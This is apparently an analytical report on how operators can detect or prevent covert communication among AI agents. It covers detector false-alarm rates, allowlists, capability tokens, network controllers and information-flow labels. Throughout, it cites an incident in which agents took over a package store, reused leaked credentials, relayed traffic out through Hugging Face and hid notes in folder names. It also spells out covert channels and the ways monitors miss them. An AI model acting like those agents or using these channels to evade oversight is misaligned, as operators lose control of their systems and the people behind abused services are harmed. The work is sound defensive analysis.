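Even a complete graph of who read what doesn't establish coordination, because an agent may read a note and ignore it. The operator also has to look at what the agent did next. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers, which two agents can easily reach independently. If a note contains an odd wrong answer and its reader then submits the same one, coincidence is unlikely. This comparison requires both the note's contents and the reader's later work, and often no single party has both. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so even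 an operator that reads everything may miss some.

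## What would false alarms cost?

Most activity on a network is innocent, so a detector that rarely makes mistakes can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Analysts then have to spend time investigating each alarm. Acting on the alarms without investigating would harm the people and agents behind the innocent traffic.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision from its recall *R*, its false-positive rate *F* and the base rate *b*. Out of *N* cases, the detector correctly flags *N* × *b* × *R* and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F*. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

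precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.011 when Li and colleagues tested it on agent traffic. If an operator applied it to a million agent runs, of which 100 were malicious, it would flag 85 of the malicious runs and about 11,000 innocent ones, so its precision would be just under 0.8%. The table shows what the precision would be at lower false-positive rates with the same recall.

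| False-positive rate | False alarms per million runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 11,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.0085% | 85 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% |

The detector would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 130 for half of its flags to be correct. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 malicious runs would only raise its precision to 0.9%.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. The malicious runs in the test involved hacking and similar misuse rather than coordination between agents, so a detector of coordination could have quite different error rates.

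Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. Even if recall fell to 70%, the share would drop only to 58%. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than recall in this setting.

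Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. By that standard, a precision of 0.8% is far too low if each flag goes straight to a person.

### How little a small test establishes

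The false-positive rate of 0.011 comes from two errors in 189 innocent runs. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with this result, runs from 0.13% to 3.8%. In the example above, the low end would mean 1,300 false alarms and a precision of 6%, and the high end 38,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.2%.

Five of the other methods raised no false alarms in 189 innocent runs, but their true false-positive rates could still be about 1.6%. A detector with a false-positive rate of *F* has a (1 − *F*)^189 chance of making no errors in that many runs, which is 5% when *F* is about 1.6%. (The upper end of the two-sided interval, which is comparable to the one above, is 1.9%.) The precision of FlowLens, which caught 20% of the malicious runs, could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 100%.

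To show with the same confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.0085%, a tester would need about 35,000 innocent runs with no false alarms. Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 collecting 3,114 runs, about 70 cents each. At that price, 35,000 runs would cost around $25,000, which a large operator could easily afford.

Making the test representative is harder. The innocent runs in ANT came from 17 kinds of task. If 1% of an operator's runs were another kind of work, such as a nightly backup, that always set off the detector, they would produce 10,000 false alarms per million runs. Repeating the original 17 tasks would never reveal the problem. An operator would do better to run the detector silently on its own traffic for a few weeks and investigate a sample of the flags.

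### Ten thousand agents make fifty million pairs

False alarms are a bigger problem for a detector that looks for communication between agents, because it has to examine pairs. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent pair in 100,000, it would raise about 500 false alarms. If 20 pairs were really communicating and the detector found them all, fewer than 4% of the pairs it flagged would be communicating.

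Each agent belongs to 9,999 pairs, so it has nearly a 10% chance of being in at least one of these false matches. An operator that paused every agent in a match would wrongly pause roughly 950 agents. Repeating the comparison every hour on fresh traffic would produce another 500 false matches each time.

An error rate of one in 100,000 is optimistic. The best rate that Bahramali and colleagues reported for matching Telegram users to channels was about one in 20,000, after an hour of traffic. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 agents would produce about 2,500 false matches.

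Groups would be easier to find than pairs if the errors were independent, but they probably are not. If 500 false matches were scattered at random among 10,000 agents, the chance of finding three agents that all match one another would be less than one in 5,000, so such a group would be strong evidence of a real connection. In practice, fifty agents that start the same job at the same moment may all match one another without exchanging anything.

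### Too many alerts

Companies usually send alerts to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones need a response. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives a rate of 12 alerts per hour for one analyst, while *After the Breach* (2024) suggests allowing about 15 minutes per alert. At these rates, checking the roughly 11,000 flags in the example would take between 900 and 2,800 hours, or about 11 to 33 hours for each malicious run found.

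That might be worth it if each malicious run could turn into another attack on Hugging Face. The bigger problem is that an analyst would see about 130 false alarms for every true one, and would have to check them all equally carefully.

Security teams already face odds like these. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of network alerts at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of the study and 25,000 in the second. An automatic system dealt with some of the later alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day. Checking them all at 12 per hour would take more than 1,100 hours of work each day.

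In the second period, successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, only 0.01% of the total. Nearly all of those 1,114 seem to have come from a single break-in, which set off 1,101 alerts.

About 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", where the system correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the activity had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners, who attributed most of their false alarms to such cases. More accurate detection doesn't remove these alarms, because the detector has made no technical mistake. A detector of communication between agents would produce a benign trigger for every authorised exchange.

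Analysts who expect an innocent explanation may accept one too readily, as OpenAI's staff perhaps did with the port sweep in June. Before the American retailer Target suffered a large data breach in 2013, its security tools raised alerts, but its security team did not act on them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the low base rate of real attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts can no longer give alerts proper attention.

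Teams can also add exceptions to a rule that raises too many false alarms. This saves time, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for "ordinary package store traffic" could remove most of the false alarms about agents, but it could also hide the next message board that agents set up in a package store.

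### Who gets blocked by mistake

False alarms waste the time of a detector's operator, who at least notices the loss. A website that wrongly blocks a visitor mostly harms that visitor, who may have no way to complain.

People who share an internet address are especially exposed to false alarms. Internet providers that lack enough addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, a practice most common in Africa and parts of Asia. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied such addresses at Cloudflare. On average, 7% of the requests from a shared address looked automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers slowed or limited the shared addresses three times as often, presumably because many people make more requests than one. Cloudflare's own bot detection did not show this bias.

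Tor users share addresses by choice, since their traffic reaches a website from the last of Tor's relays. Micallef, Cartier and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReporTor* that one user's bad behaviour can get the relay flagged, along with everyone else using it. The five researchers used Tor for their everyday browsing for a month and filed 119 problem reports. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, 61% of the reports concerned unreachable pages and 18% concerned CAPTCHAs.

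These figures don't show how often a visit fails. An older bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, gives a better idea. At least 25.8% of the 1,000 most popular websites treated Tor users worse on their home pages, rising to 31.7% when the test included three more pages per site. Shopping and banking sites were the worst. Some of these sites may have had good reasons, since attackers also use Tor, but ordinary users lost access too.

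A CAPTCHA effectively blocks people who can't solve it. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), people solved about 81% of Google's image puzzles and 71% of the harder puzzles from its competitor hCaptcha. Blind people often depend on audio versions, and *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) cites research in which people passed fewer than half of these, while a program passed 91%. At these rates, if a site wrongly challenged 10,000 people, around 1,900 would fail their first puzzle if the site used Google's image puzzles, and more than 5,000 would if it used audio.

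CAPTCHAs were the top accessibility problem in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, according to accessibilite.public.lu's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025). The survey drew 1,539 responses in December 2023 and January 2024. WebAIM did not control the sample, so it may not represent all screen-reader users.

Bot detection also blocks harmless automation. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent four automated browser set-ups to the home pages of 10,000 popular sites. One set-up, Chromium without a visible window, was refused by 15.2% of the sites, and the other three by about 7%. At least one of the four was refused by 37% of the sites hosted by Cloudflare and 26% of those hosted by Akamai, another large content delivery company. The researchers attributed about 82% of the refusing sites to bot detection, and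 most of the others may have been blocking by location or network.

The sites correctly identified these visitors as automated, but they may have been wrong to treat a single visit to a public home page as a threat. Sites will treat agents that run errands for people the same way, and the users may never find out why a task failed.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A flag doesn't have to lead to a block. The responses below run roughly from the cheapest error to the most expensive.

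| Response | Cost when the flag is wrong | Effect when the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log the activity | Storage and some loss of privacy | Preserves evidence but stops nothing |
| Slow the traffic | Delays, sometimes for everyone at a shared address | Hinders large transfers, but short notes still get through |
| Issue a challenge | A few seconds for most people, loss of access for some | Stops only agents that fail it |
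| Pause the agent | Lost time, and possibly a half-finished job | Stops the agent while somebody investigates |
| Block or shut down | Lost work or access until somebody reverses the decision | Stops the agent or closes the route, though others may remain |

With 130 false alarms for every true one, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 130 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. Logging easily passes this test. Pausing might pass too, because an operator can usually restart an agent paused by mistake. If each pause lasted half an hour, the 11,000 false alarms in the example would waste about 5,500 hours of agent time, spread over a million runs. Someone would still have to decide which agents to restart, so pausing does not save the analysts any work.

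Blocking needs much stronger evidence, especially if no person checks the decision. The Illinois centre allowed its automatic system to block only traffic that matched high-confidence patterns. Even so, about 39% of the alerts it handled had benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies. Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent "attacker" the system had blocked, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the system.

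Waiting for a person to respond can also do harm. In the break-in that set off 1,101 alerts, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. An automatic pause could have saved almost three and a half hours. I think this is a reason for operators to pause their own agents early and block them later, since a mistaken pause mostly harms the operator, who can reverse it. A website has less reason to avoid mistaken pauses, because they mostly harm strangers.

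### Getting more from weak evidence

Even with a precision of 0.8%, the detector is a reasonable first filter if something else examines the flagged runs. A flag raises the chance that a run is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 130.

Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, its errors are independent of the first's, and the operator acts only when both flag a run. Both would flag about 72 of the 100 malicious runs and only about 120 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 37%, but the operator would miss 13 more malicious runs.

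The benefit depends heavily on whether the two detectors make independent mistakes. If the second detector also flagged half of the innocent runs that the first one flagged, about 5,500 false alarms would remain and precision would be 1.3%. Two classifiers that use the same packet sizes will probably share many mistakes. Traffic patterns and a package store's own records are a better combination, because an unusual burst of packets can trigger a false alarm in a traffic detector without causing an agent to read a file that another agent wrote.

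Counting alerts by machine is another simple way to combine evidence. During the Illinois break-in, the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average machine set off 0.14 over the same length of time. But the alerts began only after the attacker had got in and started scanning other machines. Four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data raised no network alerts, so combining alerts could not have revealed them.

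The operator can also raise the base rate by watching a smaller group. If the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were among 30,000 in the hacking test, a detector with Deep Fingerprinting's error rates would flag about 1,020 of them and 320 other agents, a precision of 76%. But innocent agents in a hacking test also scan machines and try to break things. If this raised the false-positive rate to 10%, precision would fall to 26%.

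Narrowing the search helps even more when the operator is comparing pairs of agents. If only 50 of the 10,000 agents had contacted an obscure website, they would form 1,225 pairs instead of 50 million. At one error per 100,000 pairs, the operator would expect about 0.01 false matches instead of 500. The real number would be higher if the agents had similar tasks, but a person could check all 50 agents by hand.

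The operator still has to choose the right place to look. If OpenAI had watched only its package store in May 2026, it would have missed the German wiki.

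## Can agents be confined to the destinations they are permitted to reach?

A detector has to tell bad traffic from good, and when bad traffic is rare, most of its alarms are false. An operator can avoid having to make that distinction by blocking every connection not approved in advance. The operator then needs to know which connections its agents require, but not what misbehaviour looks like.

Anderson, Roscoe and Wetherall argue for this approach in *Preventing Internet Denial-of-Service with Capabilities* (2003), drawing on their experience of running PlanetLab, a testbed for new internet services. One PlanetLab project sent a few harmless but unusual packets to machines all over the internet. Only one organisation in 10,000 complained, through an automatic email from its detection system, but a tenth of the PlanetLab sites immediately disconnected their machines.

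### Allowlists and gateways

The simplest way to confine an agent is with a firewall that drops any packet whose destination isn't on an allowlist. A gateway can apply finer rules because it makes the outside connection on the agent's behalf, so it can check the site's name, the type of request and the amount of data.

OpenAI's research environment already worked roughly like this before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents installed packages from the internal store, and some could read the web through a gateway called WebCache. OpenAI says the rules varied because some tasks needed browsing or packages and others needed neither.

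Refusing by default replaces false alarms with blocked work, because an agent that needs an unlisted site can't finish its task until somebody adds the site. A busy administrator may approve a whole domain to avoid further requests, which makes the list longer and less restrictive.

An allowlist also permits or blocks each destination as a whole, although one site may offer many services. On 26 May, agents with access through WebCache found Hugging Face login tokens on the web, and one used a token to set up a program there that could relay web requests. If an allowlist includes a site that runs its users' programs, agents can therefore potentially reach much of the internet through that site.

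### How a capability works

A capability is a narrower kind of permission, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word in 1966, in a design for computers that ran several users' programs at once. The operating system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. One entry might let a program run code without reading it. The program could refer to an entry only by its position in the list, so it couldn't create a new one.

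Suppose a lead agent and its helper need packages from a store that accepts capabilities:

1. The operator issues the lead agent a token to download any package until six o'clock.
2. The lead agent narrows this to a token for one package, valid for ten minutes, and gives it to the helper. With suitable cryptography, the helper can narrow the token again but can't widen it.
3. The helper presents the token with its request.
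4. The store checks that the token is genuine and covers the request. It doesn't need a list of every helper.
5. The token expires after ten minutes. If the lead agent wants to be able to revoke access sooner, it can give the helper a token for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests to the store, and tell the forwarder to stop.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes forwarders in reply to the common claim that nobody can revoke a capability. After revocation, the helper still has its token, but the token no longer works, and neither do any copies the helper has given to other agents.

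Capabilities also address a weakness that let agents escape OpenAI's network by getting the package store to fetch pages for them. Security researchers call such a program a "confused deputy", because it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. In a strict capability system, the agent would have to give the store a token for the outside page, which the agent wouldn't have. This helps only while the store works as designed. Agents later gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's store, which would have let them use any capabilities the store held.

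A token that travels over a network is easy to copy. On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents. One remedy is to keep the real credentials away from the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes MiniScope, a system in which an intermediary makes the requests and the agent never sees a reusable credential.

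### Can a capability system keep a secret?

Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 1984, when Boebert argued that an ordinary capability machine can't stop a program with access to secrets from writing to places that less trusted programs can read. A basic rule of military security forbids such writes.

In Boebert's example, a secret program is allowed to read an unclassified file. An unclassified program puts a capability in that file that grants the right to write to it. The secret program reads the file, picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets into the file, where the unclassified program can read them.

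Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems restrict how capabilities travel. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already have capabilities for both Bob and Carol. A transfer therefore can't connect two parties that had no path between them before. To ensure that a group of programs can't pass its access to outsiders, a designer only has to check that no path leads out of the group. Miller and colleagues cite the operating system KeyKOS, which even a critic of capability systems acknowledged had confined programs in practice.

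The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Boebert's leak requires that a program with permission to read a file can also take working capabilities out of it. Designers can prevent this by storing data and capabilities separately, or by adding a check when a program picks up a capability, but the leak is possible on a machine that does neither.

The dispute matters less for agents that share a message board, because they can already exchange text through it without acquiring any new capability. Miller and colleagues' test would correctly show that these agents are not confined.

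### When the receiver decides

Anderson and colleagues proposed using capabilities against denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a victim with traffic. On today's internet, anyone can send packets to anyone, and the victim can discard them only after they have filled its connection. With capabilities, a sender first asks the receiver for permission, and checkpoints along the route drop packets that lack it.

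The receiver starts with a secret number *h*₁ and repeatedly applies a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This gives the chain *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁), *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂) and so on up to *h*ₖ. The receiver sends out *h*ₖ first, which might authorise 50 packets in the next ten seconds. When the sender has nearly used these up, the receiver reveals *h*ₖ₋₁. A checkpoint applies *H* to the new number and accepts it if the result is *h*ₖ. A chain of 100 numbers can therefore authorise 5,000 packets, and the receiver can cut the sender off within about 50 packets by not revealing the next number.

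Two later designs let routers keep fewer records. In Yaar, Perrig and Song's *SIFF*, each router adds a short mark to a sender's opening packet, and the receiver returns the collected marks to the sender as its capability. When later packets arrive, each router recomputes its mark and checks it against the one in the packet. The marks change over time, so the receiver can stop a sender by withholding the new ones.

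Yang, Wetherall and Anderson (2005), in *A DoS-limiting Network Architecture*, object that an attacker might guess SIFF's marks, which are only two bits per router, and that a sender with permission can flood the receiver until the permission expires. Their design, TVA, uses longer codes tied to the addresses of both machines, so an attacker at another address can't easily use a stolen code. It also limits how much data a sender can transmit, for example to 100 kilobytes in ten seconds.

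All of these designs stop traffic that the receiver doesn't want. If agent A wants to send agent B a note and B wants to read it, B can grant permission. Anderson and colleagues intended this, since they wanted the network to be unable to stop two consenting machines from exchanging packets. A limit like TVA's wouldn't hinder the agents much either, since 100 kilobytes would hold more than 300 notes of 307 bytes, the average length of a text message in the Telegram study.

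### The trouble with asking permission

A sender has no capability when it first asks for one, so that request travels without protection. Argyraki and Cheriton called a flood of such requests a denial-of-capability attack. According to *Portcullis* (Parno, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2007), the two showed that several thousand attackers could easily fill a typical service's request channel. They also argued that anything able to protect the requests could protect all other traffic too, which would make capabilities unnecessary.

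Parno and colleagues reply that only one request has to get through. If the network loses half of all requests, a sender needs two attempts on average, and ten attempts in a row will all fail less than once in 1,000 times. An ordinary connection that lost half its packets would be nearly useless. A defence that is far too weak for other traffic can therefore be good enough for requests.

The defence still has to give honest senders a reasonable chance of getting a request through. If 99% of requests were lost, an honest sender would need 100 attempts on average. Portcullis makes senders solve puzzles, and routers give priority to requests that took more computing. In Parno and colleagues' tests, a good desktop computer solved puzzles 38 times as fast as a smartphone. That gap is much smaller than the one they give for bandwidth, where the fastest users have more than 1,500 times as much as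 the slowest.

The objection also applies to an operator that makes its agents ask a central server for access. Heavy use by agents brought down OpenAI's package store in July, and a permission server could fail in the same way. But the operator knows which machine each request comes from, so it can limit each machine directly instead of setting puzzles.

### When a third party decides

A network can stop two agents that are both trying to communicate only if permission must come from someone other than the agents. Casado, Freedman and colleagues (2007) built Ethane, a network for offices and universities in which no two machines can communicate unless a central controller allows it.

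Each machine registers with the controller, which records the socket it is plugged into. When a machine opens a connection, the nearest switch finds no matching entry in its table and sends the first packet to the controller. If the policy allows the connection, the controller chooses a route and adds an entry to every switch along it. The switches then forward later packets on their own. To revoke the permission, the controller deletes the entries.

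The policy can refer to kinds of machine instead of addresses. One example bans internet phones from communicating with laptops, and an operator could ban agents from connecting to each other in the same way. The controller also logs which machines tried to communicate and can require traffic to pass through a gateway.

Casado and colleagues ran Ethane for four months in Stanford's computer science department, with about 300 machines and a policy of 132 lines. The controller, an ordinary desktop computer, set up each new connection in under 1.5 milliseconds at loads of up to 11,000 new connections a second. Each controller crash during a test download added roughly 10% to the total download time, so a large network would benefit from a backup controller.

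That capacity would be enough for a large group of agents. Runs in the ANT dataset averaged about 89 flows each. At that rate, 10,000 agents running at once for ten minutes each would open about 1,500 connections a second. Even at 219 flows per run, the average for tasks in which agents operated other applications, they would open about 3,700 a second.

Ethane controls connections between pairs of machines, though, and information can pass through an intermediate machine. In an example from Casado and colleagues, A may contact B but not C. If B may contact C, it can pass on A's messages. They call this a hard problem and suspect that solving it would require changes to the machines themselves.

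### A thousand agents and one store

A package store can serve as B. Suppose a thousand agents can each reach one store and nothing else. A graph of their connections would have a thousand lines to the store and none between agents. A controller like Ethane's would approve every connection.

To see who can communicate, the operator has to draw a second graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever A can leave something in the store that B can later notice. If every agent can leave things there and notice what others leave, arrows run both ways between every pair. With a thousand agents, all 499,500 pairs can communicate, although each agent is permitted to use only one destination.

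The table shows how this number changes if the operator divides the agents among several stores or lets fewer of them write. It assumes that the agents in different groups share nothing else.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can communicate |
|---|---|
| One store, everyone reads and writes | 499,500 |
| Ten stores, 100 agents each | 49,500 |
| One store, ten agents write and everyone reads | 9,945 |
| 100 stores, ten agents each | 4,500 |
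| One store per agent | 0 |
| One store that no agent can change | 0 |

With ten writers, 9,900 of the 9,945 pairs can communicate in only one direction, because the other agents can read the writers' notes but can't reply.

A single shared agent or service can reconnect agents that were separated into different stores. If 1,000 agents are split evenly between two stores, 249,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs can still communicate. If one agent can read and write in both stores and relays messages between them, every pair can communicate again. The same happens if all the agents can write to a common log and read one another's entries. An operator therefore has to check every service its agents can reach, including ones it doesn't think of as storage.

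### What it costs to separate them

Giving each agent its own store is the easiest remedy to understand. If the packages took up 500 gigabytes, a thousand full copies would need 500 terabytes. The stores could share one fixed set of packages and keep only each agent's additions separately, which would usually take far less space. Administrators would still have to keep a thousand stores running and patched. For agents meant to work together, the operator could set up one store per team. With 100 teams of ten, the 4,500 pairs of agents that share a store would all be authorised to communicate.

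A read-only store needs just one copy, but agents can no longer use it to share software they have built. Somebody else has to add new packages, so an agent that needs a missing one must wait. The operator also has to make sure that reading from the store doesn't change it. Some package stores fetch a missing package from outside when an agent asks for it and then keep a copy. If other agents can see which packages the store has kept, an agent can signal to them by choosing which packages to download.

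Partial restrictions may not be enough. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store. It then limited the types of request agents could send to the store and stopped giving new tasks the shared login. By 8 July, agents were leaving notes in folder names instead of in files.

The operator could also keep one writable store and hide each agent's activity from the others. This would use less storage than separate copies, and agents could still save their work. But the store would have to hide file names, download counts and error messages as well as the files. If an agent can't use a name because another agent has taken it, it learns a little from the refusal. The store's speed may also reveal what other agents are doing, and a single software flaw could reconnect all the agents.

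For agents with no reason to cooperate, separate copies with a shared, fixed set of packages seem the safest choice, because the separation doesn't depend on one program hiding every trace. The main drawback is the administrative work.

### The restrictions OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI set out new restrictions for its research network. Outbound connections may go only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tasks may not have any route to the internet, either direct or through another service, except a cached web service when a task needs it. Other research tasks may fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval.

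High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the physical machine. Two separate layers restrict their network access, one around the virtual machine and one across the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI is also adding technical controls to stop agents, or services they have taken over, from changing these boundaries or creating new routes out.

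The July incident provides some evidence for separate layers. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the agent after it had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The controls still worked because they were separate from that machine, but the package store had a route that bypassed both the machine and the controls.

A second layer, like a second detector, helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If both layers rely on the same software or service, one flaw in it could defeat both.

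OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can still reach. It describes this mainly as a way to stop agents getting around the network boundary. Whether it also stops them communicating with one another depends on how it is done. For instance, agents that share the cached web service can still communicate through it if one agent's requests change what another sees there.

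OpenAI also plans to test the boundaries regularly with its own models. This seems sensible, because agents found flaws in the package store that its vendor didn't know about.

### Permission for each action

Newer access-control systems for agents restrict what an agent may do at a destination. Zhou and Zhang survey several, which put their checks in different places:

- Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy, and requires approval before the policy can become more permissive.
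- AC4A works out which permissions an application's operations need.
- ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase.
- AgentBound confines the programs that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol.
- SAGA separates permission to contact another agent from permission for the requests that follow.

SAGA is the closest match for communication between agents, but it can control only the contacts that pass through it. It can't stop two agents from leaving notes for each other in a package store, because they never ask to contact each other.

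Zhou and Zhang also identify a problem that can arise when every check works correctly. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general credential for sending email, the mail server will find the credential valid even when the agent writes to Bob. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is roughly

effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the policy allows

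where ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. OpenAI's package store failed this test. The policy was to let agents install packages, but the login also let them leave files for one another, so the left side contained something that the right side didn't.

Limits on individual agents may not enforce the user's overall limit. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows the purchase of one item, and the main agent gives two helpers permission to buy one each. Both helpers stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two items. A shared counter prevents this if each helper must reserve the purchase before making it. However, a helper whose reservation is refused learns that the other has reserved the item, so the counter also passes some information between agents.

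Stricter permissions also leave some tasks with no legitimate solution. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent in this position should ask for a specific extra permission, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. OpenAI's agents instead kept looking for other routes. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. An operator can reduce the pressure to find other routes by removing impossible tasks or letting agents give up on them.

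OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. OpenAI tested this mode on actions from the July incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This could have slowed the attack on Hugging Face, but flagging most actions is weak protection if one missed action is enough for an agent to get out. Auto-review might also have missed the first notes in the package store, because the agents could write them with the ordinary login they used to install packages.

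## Can information-flow control limit what agents pass on?

Network permissions control where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may also contact a second agent that isn't allowed to see the file. Each permission can be reasonable on its own, but together they let the first agent summarise the file and send the summary to the second. Information-flow control is meant to prevent this by labelling data and blocking any transfer that the labels forbid, including transfers of data derived from the original.

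### Labels and permitted flows

Denning (1976) set out the standard model, in which processes move information between objects such as files or program variables. Each object belongs to a security class, now usually called a label. An operator combines two labels into one, and a relation defines whether information with one label may flow to an object with another.

In current notation, *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. If the only labels are "public" and "secret", then public ⊑ secret, but not the reverse. The join of two labels, *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything made from both public and secret data is therefore labelled secret.

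A label can also be a list of who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for AI agents. Removing readers from a list makes it stricter. The join of two lists is their intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read a mixture of them. Data with the list *S* may go to a destination with readers *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

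Suppose agent A has to summarise a confidential plan for job cuts:

1. Agent A opens the plan, which has the label {A, C}, and a memo template with the label {A, B, C}.
2. It writes a summary using both. The summary's label is {A, C} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A, C}.
3. It sends the summary to agent C. C is on the list, so the transfer goes ahead.
4. It tries to send the summary to agent B. B is not on the list, so the system refuses.

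Posting the summary on a wiki that all three agents can open would also fail the check, even if the post were addressed to C. The check depends on where the summary came from, not how it is worded, so agent A can't get around it by paraphrasing the plan. Paraphrasing can get past a filter that searches outgoing messages for confidential phrases.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual labels, trusted and untrusted. Untrusted data may not flow into a trusted place, though the reverse is allowed, and combining trusted with untrusted data produces untrusted data. In a group of agents, these labels can limit how much a note from one agent directs another's actions.

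### What a perfect system would guarantee

The strongest goal is *noninterference*, which means that changing the secret data never changes anything an unauthorised observer can see. Write *s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ if two starting states of a system agree on everything that agent B may read. A program *P* satisfies noninterference towards B if, for all such states,

*s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ ⇒ *P*(*s*₁) ≈ *P*(*s*₂)

If two states differ only in the plan for job cuts, B must see the same thing in both. This requirement rules out indirect leaks as well as copied text. For example, if agent A sent B the word "hello" only when the plan included B's department, B would learn something from a message with no confidential words.

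Costa and colleagues consider this too strict for practical agents. Once an agent had called a tool that might read something secret, it could hardly use any tool with effects that outsiders can see. Their system enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which applies the same test separately to each possible sequence of actions. This property covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

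Zhou and Zhang report that there are machine-checked proofs of noninterference for LLMbda, a formal model of agents' conversations and the code they generate. These proofs apply to a real system only to the extent that it behaves like the model.

### Carrying labels between machines

On a single computer, the operating system can store the labels and enforce the rule. When data moves to another computer, its label has to go with it, and the receiving computer has to enforce the rule too. An ordinary router can't add the labels, because encrypted packets don't show which file their contents came from.

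*Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) introduced DStar, which extends labels across a network. Cryptography protects the exchanges between machines, and each machine's operating system enforces the restrictions locally. DStar is designed for applications built mostly from untrusted code, so it suits agents well. Zeldovich and colleagues used it to build a web server that limits the damage from untrustworthy application programs.

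Suppose agent C runs on a different machine from agent A. Before sending the summary, A's machine must verify that it is connected to C's machine and that C's machine can be relied on to enforce this label. If C's machine ignored labels, C could forward the summary to B, and nothing on A's side would prevent it. The routers in between don't have to be trustworthy, since they handle only encrypted data.

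DStar does not require any machine that everyone trusts completely. A company could trust one machine to protect its sales figures without trusting it to protect its payroll. But whatever enforces the labels has to be out of the agent's reach. Labels enforced inside the virtual machine that an OpenAI agent took over on 9 July would have been useless from then on.

### Labels for language models

A language model combines everything in its context when it writes, so it is hard to tell which sources influenced a particular sentence. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. Four recent designs use ordinary code outside the model to do this or to avoid the need for it.

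Their tests mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. These attacks come from outsiders, whereas OpenAI's agents communicated on their own initiative. The results are only indirect evidence about agents that do this.

#### FIDES

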